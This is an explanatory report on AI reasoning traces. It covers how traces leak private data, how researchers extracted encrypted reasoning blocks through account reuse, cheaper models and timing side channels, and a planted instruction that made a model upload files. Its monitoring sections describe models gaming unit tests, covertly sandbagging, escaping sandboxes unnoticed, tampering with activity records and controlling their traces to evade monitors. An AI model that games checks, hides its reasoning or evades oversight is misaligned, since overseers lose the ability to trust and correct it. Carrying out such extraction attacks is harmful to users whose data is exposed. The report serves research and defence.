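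A user's age in a trace harms them only when someone else reads it, such as the restaurant, an employee with access to the logs, or an attacker who gets the model to repeat its reasoning. That attack exposed extra private data in about a quarter of Green and colleagues' tests. The risk therefore depends on whose data the model has seen and who reads the trace. An assistant that handles one person's calendar and shows its reasoning only to that person is fairly safe, but one that answers strangers on that person's behalf isn't.

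*Leaky Thoughts* is limited because it used synthetic profiles and tested only open models. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, extended the research to six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. They put personal data in the prompt, told the models not to repeat it and then asked for it. On average, the models leaked it in 52.3% of trials when asked directly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. For o3, which leaked least, the rate rose from about 17% to 64%.

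These results support the main finding but don't quite replicate it, because the reasoning was text the models wrote on request rather than their own traces. The step-by-step prompt was also worded differently from the direct one, which could account for some of the increase. Ahrend and colleagues did revise one of the earlier conclusions, finding that a larger reasoning budget increased leaks in some models and reduced them in others.

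Green and colleagues tried replacing private details in the trace before the model wrote its answer, which made the answers about 3 percentage points more private and 8 points less useful on average. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, with large reductions in leaks and little loss of usefulness. Instructions in the prompt worked best for the strongest models, while weaker ones needed extra training. In *Leaky Thoughts*, by contrast, models mostly ignored such instructions.

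Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, suspected that models leaked private information because they were bad at following any instruction about their reasoning. They trained six small models on instructions unrelated to privacy, such as to reason in bullet points or in the voice of Jack Sparrow. Privacy scores rose by more than 20 points on average in each of two tests, though some models became less useful. The leaks therefore seem to be at least partly a training problem rather than an unavoidable result of reasoning, but a deployer can't assume that any particular model has had the right training.

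### Confidential instructions

A model reasons over its system prompt, so the deployer's instructions can appear in a trace, just as a user's age can. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to offer a 10% discount, and to go up to 25% only if the customer threatens to leave. If the trace shows the model considering whether the customer has made a threat yet, it would reveal the strategy. The shop would lose money, and its competitors could copy the instructions. Customers would benefit, and some would argue that the shop should have told them about the rule anyway.

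The evidence here is thinner. The closest test, from Puerto and colleagues, puts a secret and a password in the system prompt and forbids the model to write either in its reasoning. The new training raised one model's privacy score by about 52 percentage points, so before training it must have leaked something in more than half of the cases. But a password is an artificial secret, and the test doesn't show how often traces reveal the business rules and product plans that real deployers want to protect.

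### Harmful content behind a safe answer

A model may work through a dangerous request in some detail before it decides to refuse. Anyone who can read the trace then gets the material despite the refusal and could use it to harm others. Green and colleagues cite two 2025 studies which found that open models such as DeepSeek-R1 often produced harmful content in their traces even when their final answers were safe. Anthropic encrypted this kind of material in Claude 3.7's traces.

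How much a visible trace helps an attacker depends on its detail. A trace that names a dangerous chemical before the model refuses adds little to what a search engine would find, while one that works out quantities and steps could be as harmful as a full answer. Visible reasoning can also help people get round a model's refusals. A deployer who shows traces therefore has to run its safety filters on both the reasoning and the answer before displaying them.

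## Does hiding the reasoning keep it secret?

Hiding the reasoning trace keeps it from people who simply use the product. Until the summer of 2026, it gave much weaker protection against people who tried to extract the trace. Providers had been giving developers encrypted copies, and a group of researchers recovered readable text from more than 300,000 of them. The providers have since fixed the flaw that allowed this, though the fix has some drawbacks for developers. Encryption still can't make the trace completely secret.

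### Why the customer carries the trace

A language model keeps no record of earlier requests, so the deployer's software sends the whole conversation again each time a person adds a message. The visible messages don't include the hidden reasoning, so the software sends that back too, as encrypted blocks. The provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers instead, but storage costs money and some customers don't allow it.

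Losing the reasoning matters most when a model is partway through a task. Google's *Thought signatures*, a guide to its version of these blocks, gives the example of a user who wants to check a flight and, if it's delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model asks the deployer's software to look up the flight, then stops. The software reports that the flight is delayed until noon, and the model must resume the task and book a taxi for ten. If the encrypted block from the first step is missing, Gemini 3 models reject the request.

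The encryption also lets the provider detect tampering. Without that check, a customer could write false reasoning into a block and the model would treat it as its own.

But nothing tied a block to the customer, conversation or model it came from. Although nobody could read or change a block, anyone could submit it. This had some advantages, since a customer could switch models mid-conversation or edit earlier messages without losing the reasoning.

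### A weekend project in May

The cryptographer Matthew Green (not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*) came across the blocks through an error message while setting up an AI agent. He spent a weekend testing them and published the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026).

The provider's server rejected a block if Green had changed any of the encrypted data, but accepted an unchanged block sent back in the wrong order or in a different conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted blocks from a different account. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning, including customers who had chosen not to have their data stored.

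The server might have accepted a block without the model using it, so Green tested that too. He had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number, then moved the block to a new conversation on another account. The model there produced the same number without being asked. But if Green had told the model not to reveal the data, it mostly didn't, even in the new conversation. He suspected that someone could get around this, and published partly so that others would try.

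Green also found a way to learn secrets without reading the blocks. A block gets longer when the model reasons for longer, and customers can also see the token count and time the response. If the amount of reasoning depends on a secret, these measurements can expose it. Green tested this on an eight-bit secret that the model had instructions not to reveal. With ten trials for each bit, the length of the reasoning showed which bits were ones. Response times gave a similar signal, so this method could work through an ordinary chat product. However, it is slow, and at the same rate a ten-character password would take about 800 requests.

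Green reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications, but thought it might add a warning to its documentation. Green found Anthropic's decision reasonable and told his readers not to expect a dramatic result. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across conversations and accounts, though he couldn't say exactly what might go wrong.

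### What the August paper recovered

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, got cheaper models to write out the hidden reasoning of stronger models from the same provider. Many of the cheaper models could read the stronger models' reasoning blocks, and cheaper models often lack the stronger models' thorough training against revealing reasoning. The method worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July, except on Claude Fable 5, because none of the other Claude models tested could read its blocks.

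The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared lengths. According to Panfilov and colleagues' companion post for the security company Snyk, the median recovered trace was exactly as long as the original at all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of traces were within 5% of the original length. A model making up the text would be unlikely to match the length so consistently, though this doesn't prove that every word was correct.

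Developers often post full records of AI agents' sessions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, for example so that others can reproduce their work. Panfilov and colleagues then collected 6,708 of these records and decoded the 315,320 encrypted blocks in them. They used a language model to look for private information, and found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys (which software uses to log in to a service). Some of this came from benchmark tests involving invented people, so the table shows only what they found in genuine user sessions.

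| Kind of information | Distinct items in genuine sessions |
|---|---|
| API keys | 62 |
| Passwords | 33 |
| Access tokens | 24 |
| Private keys | 7 |
| Names | 130 |
| Postal addresses | 36 |
| Personal email addresses | 30 |
| IP addresses | 6 |

Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private. But a session can have dozens of blocks, and about one session in twenty leaked at least one sensitive item.

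The people who posted these records often could not have known what was in them. Of 704 private items in a broader count from genuine sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The model may have drawn some of these from its memory of earlier conversations. In other cases, the user may have deleted the information from the visible text before posting, but the encrypted copy stayed in the block.

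Asking the agent to remove sensitive data could even make the leak worse, because the model had to find the data first and often listed it in its hidden reasoning. In one posted session, an OpenAI coding model wrote out the API keys it needed to remove before the code went public.

These counts are rough, because a language model did the labelling and the search wasn't exhaustive. They also cover only sessions that people were willing to post. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more sensitive material. This seems likely, since companies use agents on customer records and internal systems they would never publish.

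The same fault also made distillation cheaper, because decoding 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720. Anyone copying the model with blocks from public logs wouldn't have had to query it, so a provider watching for suspicious use might not have noticed. The fault also exposed harmful material behind safe answers. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered a question about car theft with harmless advice for manufacturers, but its reasoning contained details that a thief could use.

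An attacker could also use a block to plant instructions. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol another model's block, which contained an instruction to upload presentations to an outside server. When they then asked for a script to add a thank-you slide to a presentation, the script added the slide and also uploaded the file. The model had treated the planted instruction as its own earlier reasoning. A monitor that read only the visible conversation wouldn't have found the source of the problem, but the provider could have found it by decrypting the block.

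### What the summaries had left out

The decoded traces also gave outsiders a rare chance to check reasoning summaries against the full reasoning. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a geometry problem from a mathematics competition. The summary describes a methodical attempt that uses the law of cosines and looks for a pattern in the triangles. In the decoded trace, the model recognises the problem and states the correct answer, 60, before doing any work. A student who read only the summary would think the model had derived the answer from scratch.

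Panfilov and colleagues report many unfaithful summaries but don't estimate how common they are. They also report apparent cases of models considering cheating in real user sessions. In one, GPT-5.2 had to write a program to factor 15 using a simulated quantum computer. It wrote that it "could cheat by returning 3 and 5 regardless", then settled on attempting the calculation and using 3 and 5 if that failed.

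Findings like these led the researchers to question whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all. Encryption lets a model think about harmful information without passing it on. But it also prevents users from seeing what a block contains about them or whether someone has tampered with their session, and it leaves oversight of the reasoning to a few people. The researchers suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, since they would give up less commercial advantage by revealing it.

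### The repairs and their costs

All three providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article about its changes, confirms that a user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block.

OpenAI and Anthropic now describe several checks on reasoning blocks in their developer guides. If a block fails a check, the server usually drops the block and the model continues without it. The table also includes refusals, which depend on the request rather than the block.

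| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs legitimate developers |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | A stranger decoding a block from a posted or leaked log | Moving to an unlinked account in the middle of a task loses the earlier reasoning |
| End-user check (OpenAI) | One user of a product reusing another user's block | The developer has to identify users consistently from one request to the next |
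| Model check | A weaker model revealing a stronger model's reasoning | Switching to a cheaper model partway through loses the earlier reasoning |
| Conversation check | Someone putting a block into an altered conversation to draw out its contents | Editing earlier messages can cause an error or lose the reasoning |
| Refusals | Direct requests for the model to reproduce its reasoning | Some innocent requests for an explanation may fail |

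The conversation check probably causes the most trouble. Developers of long-running agents often rewrite the history, for example by replacing old messages with a summary to save space, inserting a reminder or changing which tools the agent can use. On Claude models with this check, any of these edits can cause an error. Developers can have the affected blocks dropped instead, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because the model may then generate many more tokens. Anthropic now offers its own features for shortening a conversation and changing tools partway through.

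OpenAI's version is more lenient. Developers can delete whole items from the history without losing the reasoning, as long as they don't edit the ones that remain.

OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes developers' requests on to various providers, warns that enforcement of Anthropic's conversation check depends on the provider. The same code might therefore work with one provider and fail with another.

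The model handling a request can also change without the developer choosing it. When a Claude model refuses a request and a fallback model takes over, the fallback can't read the first model's reasoning. The model check is therefore a nuisance for pipelines that pass work between models.

The protection still varies between models and accounts. Anthropic applies the conversation check to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies the check only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. Its account check covers different models: Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's conversation and end-user checks begin with GPT-6.2. A company with logs from several models can't assume that all the blocks in them have the same protection.

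Providers could avoid much of this by keeping the traces themselves and giving customers only a random reference number. A stranger who found the number in a log would have nothing to decode. OpenAI already lets developers continue a stored conversation this way, but the method doesn't suit customers who want the provider to store nothing. A provider could also delete the reasoning after every turn, which would leave no block to steal, but the model would then have to work without its earlier reasoning.

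The August repairs also addressed only one way to extract hidden reasoning. In October, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reported another way to extract OpenAI's.

### Why some leakage will remain

Even perfect checks would leave the trace only "semi-hidden", as Panfilov and colleagues put it, because the model must be able to read its own reasoning when a block is sent back. A customer can therefore return a block to the right model, from the right account and in the right conversation, and try to get the model to reveal its contents. Only the model's training and the provider's filters then protect the reasoning, and both are much less dependable than encryption. The paper's proposal for tying blocks to their context would make large-scale extraction harder, but it wouldn't stop someone from replaying an entire conversation in order.

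Better encryption would not stop the leaks through length and timing either. Green thought that a model might have to decide whether a request was acceptable before reasoning about it, but that decision often takes reasoning too.

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that an attacker may not need the blocks. The researchers tested whether prompting alone could get a model to repeat its hidden reasoning in its visible answer. They used six open-weight models so that they could record the real traces and compare them with the visible answers.

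The exposed reasoning's similarity to the model's usual trace ranged from 0.09 to 0.36, on a scale where identical texts score 1. For one mid-sized model, the score was 0.17 when the researchers simply asked it to repeat its reasoning and 0.32 with their method. The largest model leaked the least, but leakage didn't fall reliably with size, and a model from a different family leaked the most.

These scores are far below what a perfect copy would get. The prompting also changed how the models reasoned, so the exposed text was often closer to a model's reasoning under the unusual prompt than to its normal trace. But the text was still useful for copying. In the study's best set-up, a student model trained on it scored 25% higher on average than one trained on summaries, and reached almost 97% of the score of one trained on the real traces.

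Lu and colleagues tried three defences. Two prompt-level defences made little difference, while one based on extra training made extraction less reliable but didn't prevent it. They deliberately didn't test closed commercial models, which may have stronger defences, so their results don't show how often Claude or GPT would leak in this way. They do show that removing the trace from the interface isn't enough by itself.

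### Handling logs that contain encrypted blocks

Providers can reasonably rely on concealment to make copying slower and more expensive, since losing a few traces to a determined attacker takes away very little of their advantage. But nobody should rely on it to protect a password, because a single leaked credential that works may let someone into a company's systems.

Encrypted blocks also last much longer than the conversations they come from. jqit_suwa counted 5,419 of them, totalling 19.6 MB, in the logs of Anthropic's coding agent on one computer (*AIの思考ログは、暗号化されているから安全ではなかった*, "AI thought logs weren't safe just because they were encrypted"). A block that nobody outside the provider can read today may become readable if someone finds another fault. Providers could make old blocks permanently useless by retiring their keys, as Panfilov and colleagues recommend, but customers would then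 lose the reasoning in any old session they wanted to resume.

Companies should therefore protect these logs as carefully as the most sensitive material the agent has handled. Searching the visible text won't find passwords inside a reasoning block. Panfilov and colleagues advise removing every reasoning block before sharing a log. They also advise treating anything sensitive in logs already shared as potentially exposed, which for credentials means replacing them.

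Removing a secret while continuing the same conversation is harder. Anthropic tells developers to delete every reasoning block after the first place the secret appears, since the model may have repeated it in any of them. If the user pasted in a password at the start of a long session, the developer has to delete almost all of the model's reasoning so far.

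## How much does a monitor gain by reading the reasoning?

Encrypting a trace keeps it from customers, but the provider can still decrypt it and run a monitor over the text. In tests from 2025, monitors that read the trace caught far more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so this advantage is probably shrinking.

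### Catching a model that skips its tests

The clearest measurement comes from a training run at OpenAI, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025). The company was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model on coding tasks, where it had to add a feature to a program so that all of the program's unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) would pass. The model found that it could pass without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by making the test software skip them. Both tricks earned rewards in training, so they soon spread to nearly every task.

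GPT-4o, a weaker model, looked for cheating in two set-ups. One monitor saw only the model's actions and final output, and the other also saw the trace. The researchers then searched the code for text that identified the two tricks, to count the cases each monitor had missed.

| | Monitor reads actions only | Monitor reads actions and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early: share caught | 40% | 93% |
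| Skipping the tests: share caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both tricks: share caught | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alerts that the text search confirmed | 81% | 77% |

With only the model's actions to go on, GPT-4o missed 40% of the cheating, eight times as much as the monitor that could also read the trace. A simple text search could have found these cheats. The trace helped because the model often wrote its plan there in plain words. In another case from the same run, the model wrote that a genuine solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the check so that it always returned true.

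The 95% figure covers only two tricks that the researchers already knew about. They hadn't come across many other cheats that the monitor missed, but they hadn't looked for them systematically.

### What the gain means for human reviewers

Cheating was very common in that training run, so most alerts were correct. Misbehaviour should be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a company runs an agent 100,000 times and it misbehaves in 100 of those runs. Suppose also the monitor catches bad runs at the rates Baker and colleagues found, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the 99,900 harmless runs. The last column shows what happens if reading the trace doubles the false alarms.

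| | Actions only | Actions and trace | Actions and trace, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught | 60 | 95 | 95 |
| Bad runs missed | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 | 1,998 |
| Alerts to review | 1,059 | 1,094 | 2,093 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 5.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Review time at 10 minutes an alert | 177 hours | 182 hours | 349 hours |

If the false alarm rate stays at 1%, a monitor that reads the trace gives the reviewers only 35 more alerts, all of them real. Finding them is well worth six extra hours of work.

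Reading the trace helps much less with the reviewers' main problem, the 999 false alarms. More than nine in ten alerts are still false, and people who dismiss alerts all day may start to dismiss the real ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, because the team would have about 195 alerts to review and almost half would be real.

Better detection also helps a team less if it can't review every alert. If reviewers have time for 200 alerts and pick them at random, they will find about 11 bad runs with the action monitor and 17 with the trace monitor. The team needs more reviewers, or a way to put the most serious alerts first, to get the full benefit of the trace.

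The last column drops the assumption of equal false alarm rates, which may be too generous to the trace monitor. The figures from Baker and colleagues imply that this monitor raised about twice as many unconfirmed alerts for each actual trick as the action monitor did. Some of these alerts probably caught other kinds of cheating, since the monitor looked for any cheating and the text search covered only two tricks. A company can find out which column applies to it only by checking a sample of its own alerts.

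Human reviewers already can't keep up with AI activity. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers use models to monitor training, but people review only part of what those models flag. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) cites a researcher who concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that AI agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without using more AI.

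That incident also shows that a readable trace gives no warning if nobody reads it in time. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

### A wider set of tests

Two coding tricks are a narrow basis for judging monitors in general. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, describes a broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

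- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can work out why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems, and check whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests check whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

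The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, explains that the score is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it does not flag. In the example of 100,000 runs, the action monitor would score 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.59, and the trace monitor about 0.94. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

A monitor with a high score can still raise too many alerts to manage. One that caught 95% of bad runs and raised false alarms on 10% of harmless ones would score about 0.86. In the example, it would produce over 10,000 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them would be for bad runs.

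With GPT-5 Thinking as the main monitor, OpenAI found that reading the trace worked much better than reading actions and answers alone in almost every setting. OpenAI rated most leading reasoning models as fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. For comparison, it tested three models from other companies that gave access to their full traces, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A provider can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller model that reasons at length. The two can reach similar results, but more of the smaller model's work will be in the text. OpenAI calls the extra computation the smaller model needs a "monitorability tax" and suggests that providers may have to accept it when the stakes are high.

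Monitors also improved when they reasoned for longer, and improved faster if they could read the trace. This is encouraging for efforts to supervise stronger models with weaker, trusted ones.

OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Reading the reasoning behind the model's reply helped monitors, especially if the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The reply alone helped less. OpenAI concluded that models aren't forthcoming with users but reveal more in their reasoning. A provider could save this method for suspicious cases, since it adds no work until someone asks the question.

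The results have some weaknesses. Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, and each evaluation covers only one aspect of their reasoning. OpenAI also designed the tests, ran them and trained most of the models. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score, so outsiders can now check some of this work.

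### Reading a summary instead

The monitors in OpenAI's published comparisons read the trace, the actions and answers, or everything. None read a summary, so the results don't measure how much worse a monitor performs with only a summary, which is the most that customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can get. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers offer, describes monitoring by OpenAI's customers as "structurally limited" for this reason.

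A monitor that reads the actions and an honest summary would probably do better than one that reads only the actions, and worse than one that reads the trace. In the example, it would catch between 60 and 95 of the 100 bad runs. A misleading summary could even bring the number below 60 if it made a suspicious action look innocent.

Summaries can mislead a monitor. The summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on the geometry problem would have led one checking whether the model had worked out its answer to the wrong conclusion.

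Providers could fairly easily measure how much a monitor loses by reading a summary instead of the full trace, because they have both. They would run the same monitor on the same set of runs, giving it the actions with the trace, the actions with the summary, and the actions alone. They would need to hold the false alarm rate constant, because a monitor can catch more misbehaviour just by flagging more runs. Outsiders could do something similar with open-weight models, but they would have to supply their own summariser, which might leave out different things from Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

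Until a company has such a figure for the summaries it receives, it shouldn't assume that its monitor performs like one that reads traces.

### What the trace leaves out

A monitor can fail even when it reads the full trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways this can happen: the trace may omit relevant information, it may be too hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear trace. Better monitors can help with misjudgements and perhaps with obscure writing, but they can't recover information the trace omits.

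In 2025, Anthropic measured omissions of this kind by giving models questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about a quarter of the time, so a monitor that relied on such an admission would have missed the rest of the cases.

This result is bad for anyone who wants to use traces as explanations, but it matters less for catching complicated misbehaviour. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. A plan to break into another company's systems would normally take many more steps. In METR's later experiments, a detector recognised almost every use of a planted clue, which supports this reading.

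For the intervention tests in its December evaluations, OpenAI adapted Anthropic's method to newer models. Across the evaluations, OpenAI's models were generally very easy to monitor. The clear exception was Scruples, a task that tests whether a monitor can spot reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low. A model doesn't need a plan to flatter the user, so it can slant its advice without leaving much in the trace, and users who rely on that advice could still be harmed.

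*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave an answer, and finds that monitors can fail even on tasks that require written reasoning. This weakens the case for some researchers' hope that traces will at least reveal misbehaviour that a model can't carry out without writing out its reasoning. The experiments used small models and harmless behaviours, so they don't show how often monitors would fail with a leading model that was trying to do damage.

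### How monitoring became harder in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning traces. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its trace will probably find it hard to hide anything there.

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and its test results were much worse. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes them from the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking successfully controlled its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

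Astra can also solve much harder problems than earlier models without writing any working. AISI tested this with maths problems and published its results in December. The Chinese technology site ifeng Tech, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* ("Has AI learned to do sums in its head and dodge monitoring?"), reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested earlier solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

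These times measure how difficult the problems are, and the model may answer in seconds. When AISI contributed an earlier estimate to Astra's system card, it warned that the figure might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. Maths problems are also an imperfect guide to how well a model could plan something harmful without writing out its reasoning. Still, even a much smaller increase would mean that a model could make more of its decisions without producing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

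AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and doesn't report how often models leave content out in normal use.

In tests covered by the December report, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

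That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The figure therefore doesn't predict how often the released model would escape from a real company's systems, but it does show that monitors can't make up for a less informative trace just by watching actions, at least where the surrounding security is weak.

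Other developers report similar problems. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models but still found its reasoning legible and informative. In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had predicted this sort of decline after interviewing 25 experts. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that some of the properties monitors depend on were weakening faster than they had expected.

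In November, OpenAI published research into the causes. Some changes to a model's architecture help it reason without writing, and so does a stronger base model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both make a model better at controlling its trace. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

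This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's December 2025 finding that reinforcement learning hadn't noticeably harmed monitorability. That earlier study measured how well monitors actually did, in only two training runs, and OpenAI warned that the result might not hold for larger runs.

Reading traces still catches things that nobody would otherwise know about. According to ifeng Tech, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. Researchers who saw only its good behaviour might have trusted the result too much. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents were open about this in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered that reasoning.

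AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. *Monitorability Is Trainable* offers some hope that developers could reverse it deliberately. Its training method made models easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already declined. Nobody yet knows how well those gains would survive further training or a model that tried to evade its monitor. Developers also have to avoid penalising bad thoughts so heavily that models learn to hide them.

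### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. That week, The Information reported that the company had improved the model's performance with a new technique that might have made its reasoning less transparent. Other reports identified the technique as recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Such a model passes its hidden state through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. This allows more computation per token, but none of the extra computation appears in the reasoning trace.

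This is a fairly mild form of latent reasoning, since the model still writes a trace. Critics worried that it would eventually lead OpenAI to models that write no trace. Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, told Axios that researchers' lack of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

OpenAI disputed the report. According to Mills, it said that Astra's thinking hadn't moved into a hidden layer. The model wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier ones, but OpenAI hadn't intended this. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than a change in architecture or training that directly targeted the trace.

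Accounts of what OpenAI has admitted don't quite agree. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats it as settled that the model uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and says OpenAI believes this has harmed monitoring only minimally. Davies and Bearman, writing later, say OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the use of recurrent depth, and that no leading model is confirmed to use latent reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater intelligence explains much of the decline in monitorability, but argues that it can't explain all of it because the drop was much larger than the trend from earlier models would predict. The post also points out that monitorability fell most in tests where the reasoning might count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions, and hardly changed in some others. That pattern would fit a model that had learned to leave such reasoning out,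 but it could also arise if those tasks needed less written reasoning.

OpenAI's November research weakens its defence a little, because it confirms that some architectural changes help models reason without writing. It doesn't follow that the changes in Astra had a large effect, and outsiders can't easily check this from the length of the trace. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two open looped Ouro models at different numbers of loops. On most tasks the traces stayed about the same length, and changes in monitorability weren't significantly related to changes in length.

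If a change in architecture caused the decline, a developer can undo the change but will lose some performance. If the decline comes from intelligence itself, every better model will be harder to monitor unless researchers find a remedy.

For now, OpenAI relies on monitors that read both Astra's trace and its actions, and Korbak said that these still worked reliably. This is believable for sabotage, because a destructive model eventually has to do something the monitor can see. The claim is less reassuring for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to appear less capable. A poor answer looks like an honest failure, so the evidence has to come from the trace. OpenAI's tests suggested that the company probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

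In the same tests, however, a monitor that could read everything always noticed when Astra had to work secretly on a second maths problem. OpenAI concluded that the model probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, and that evasion may therefore be limited to tasks it can do without a reasoning trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* rejects that inference, because the model could still write out the harmless parts of a task while keeping the incriminating parts out of its reasoning. The paper compares it to a revolutionary who can use a notebook for train times, even though the secret police will read it, as long as he doesn't write down the plot.

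Outside testing hasn't settled the disagreement. AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent before the release, and it had little time for the tests it did run.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to measure monitorability and report it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires companies to file this information with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The code is voluntary, so the requirement applies only to companies that sign it, and their filings may not be shared with anyone outside the AI Office.

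The public has to rely on what developers choose to disclose. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators for developers to report, including how much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone. They reviewed disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none covered all five, though each indicator had been reported by at least one company. The companies also use different tests, many of them private, so a regulator could learn from a filing that a model is harder to monitor than its predecessor but have no good way to compare it with a competitor's model.

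## Does showing reasoning to users make it less useful for monitoring?

Models are already getting harder to monitor without anyone intending it. A provider could speed this up by training the trace to look good, and when OpenAI hid o1's trace in 2024 it argued that showing it would create pressure to do so. The argument has four steps:

1. Once users can read the trace, it becomes part of the product.
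2. The provider then comes under pressure to make it polite and safe, as it does with answers.
3. Training a model to write presentable traces teaches it to leave out what a monitor needs.
4. The provider should therefore hide the trace from users and leave it untrained.

There is good evidence that training can do this kind of damage. There is much weaker evidence that showing traces to users leads to such training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally trained on traces they were hiding.

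### Does an audience create pressure?

A model's reasoning trace can contain harmful material even when its answer is a refusal, so a company that shows traces to users has to keep that material from reaching them.

Developers can deal with problems in a reasoning trace when they display it, instead of training the model to avoid them. When Anthropic showed Claude 3.7's trace, it encrypted the harmful passages and warned users about the tone.

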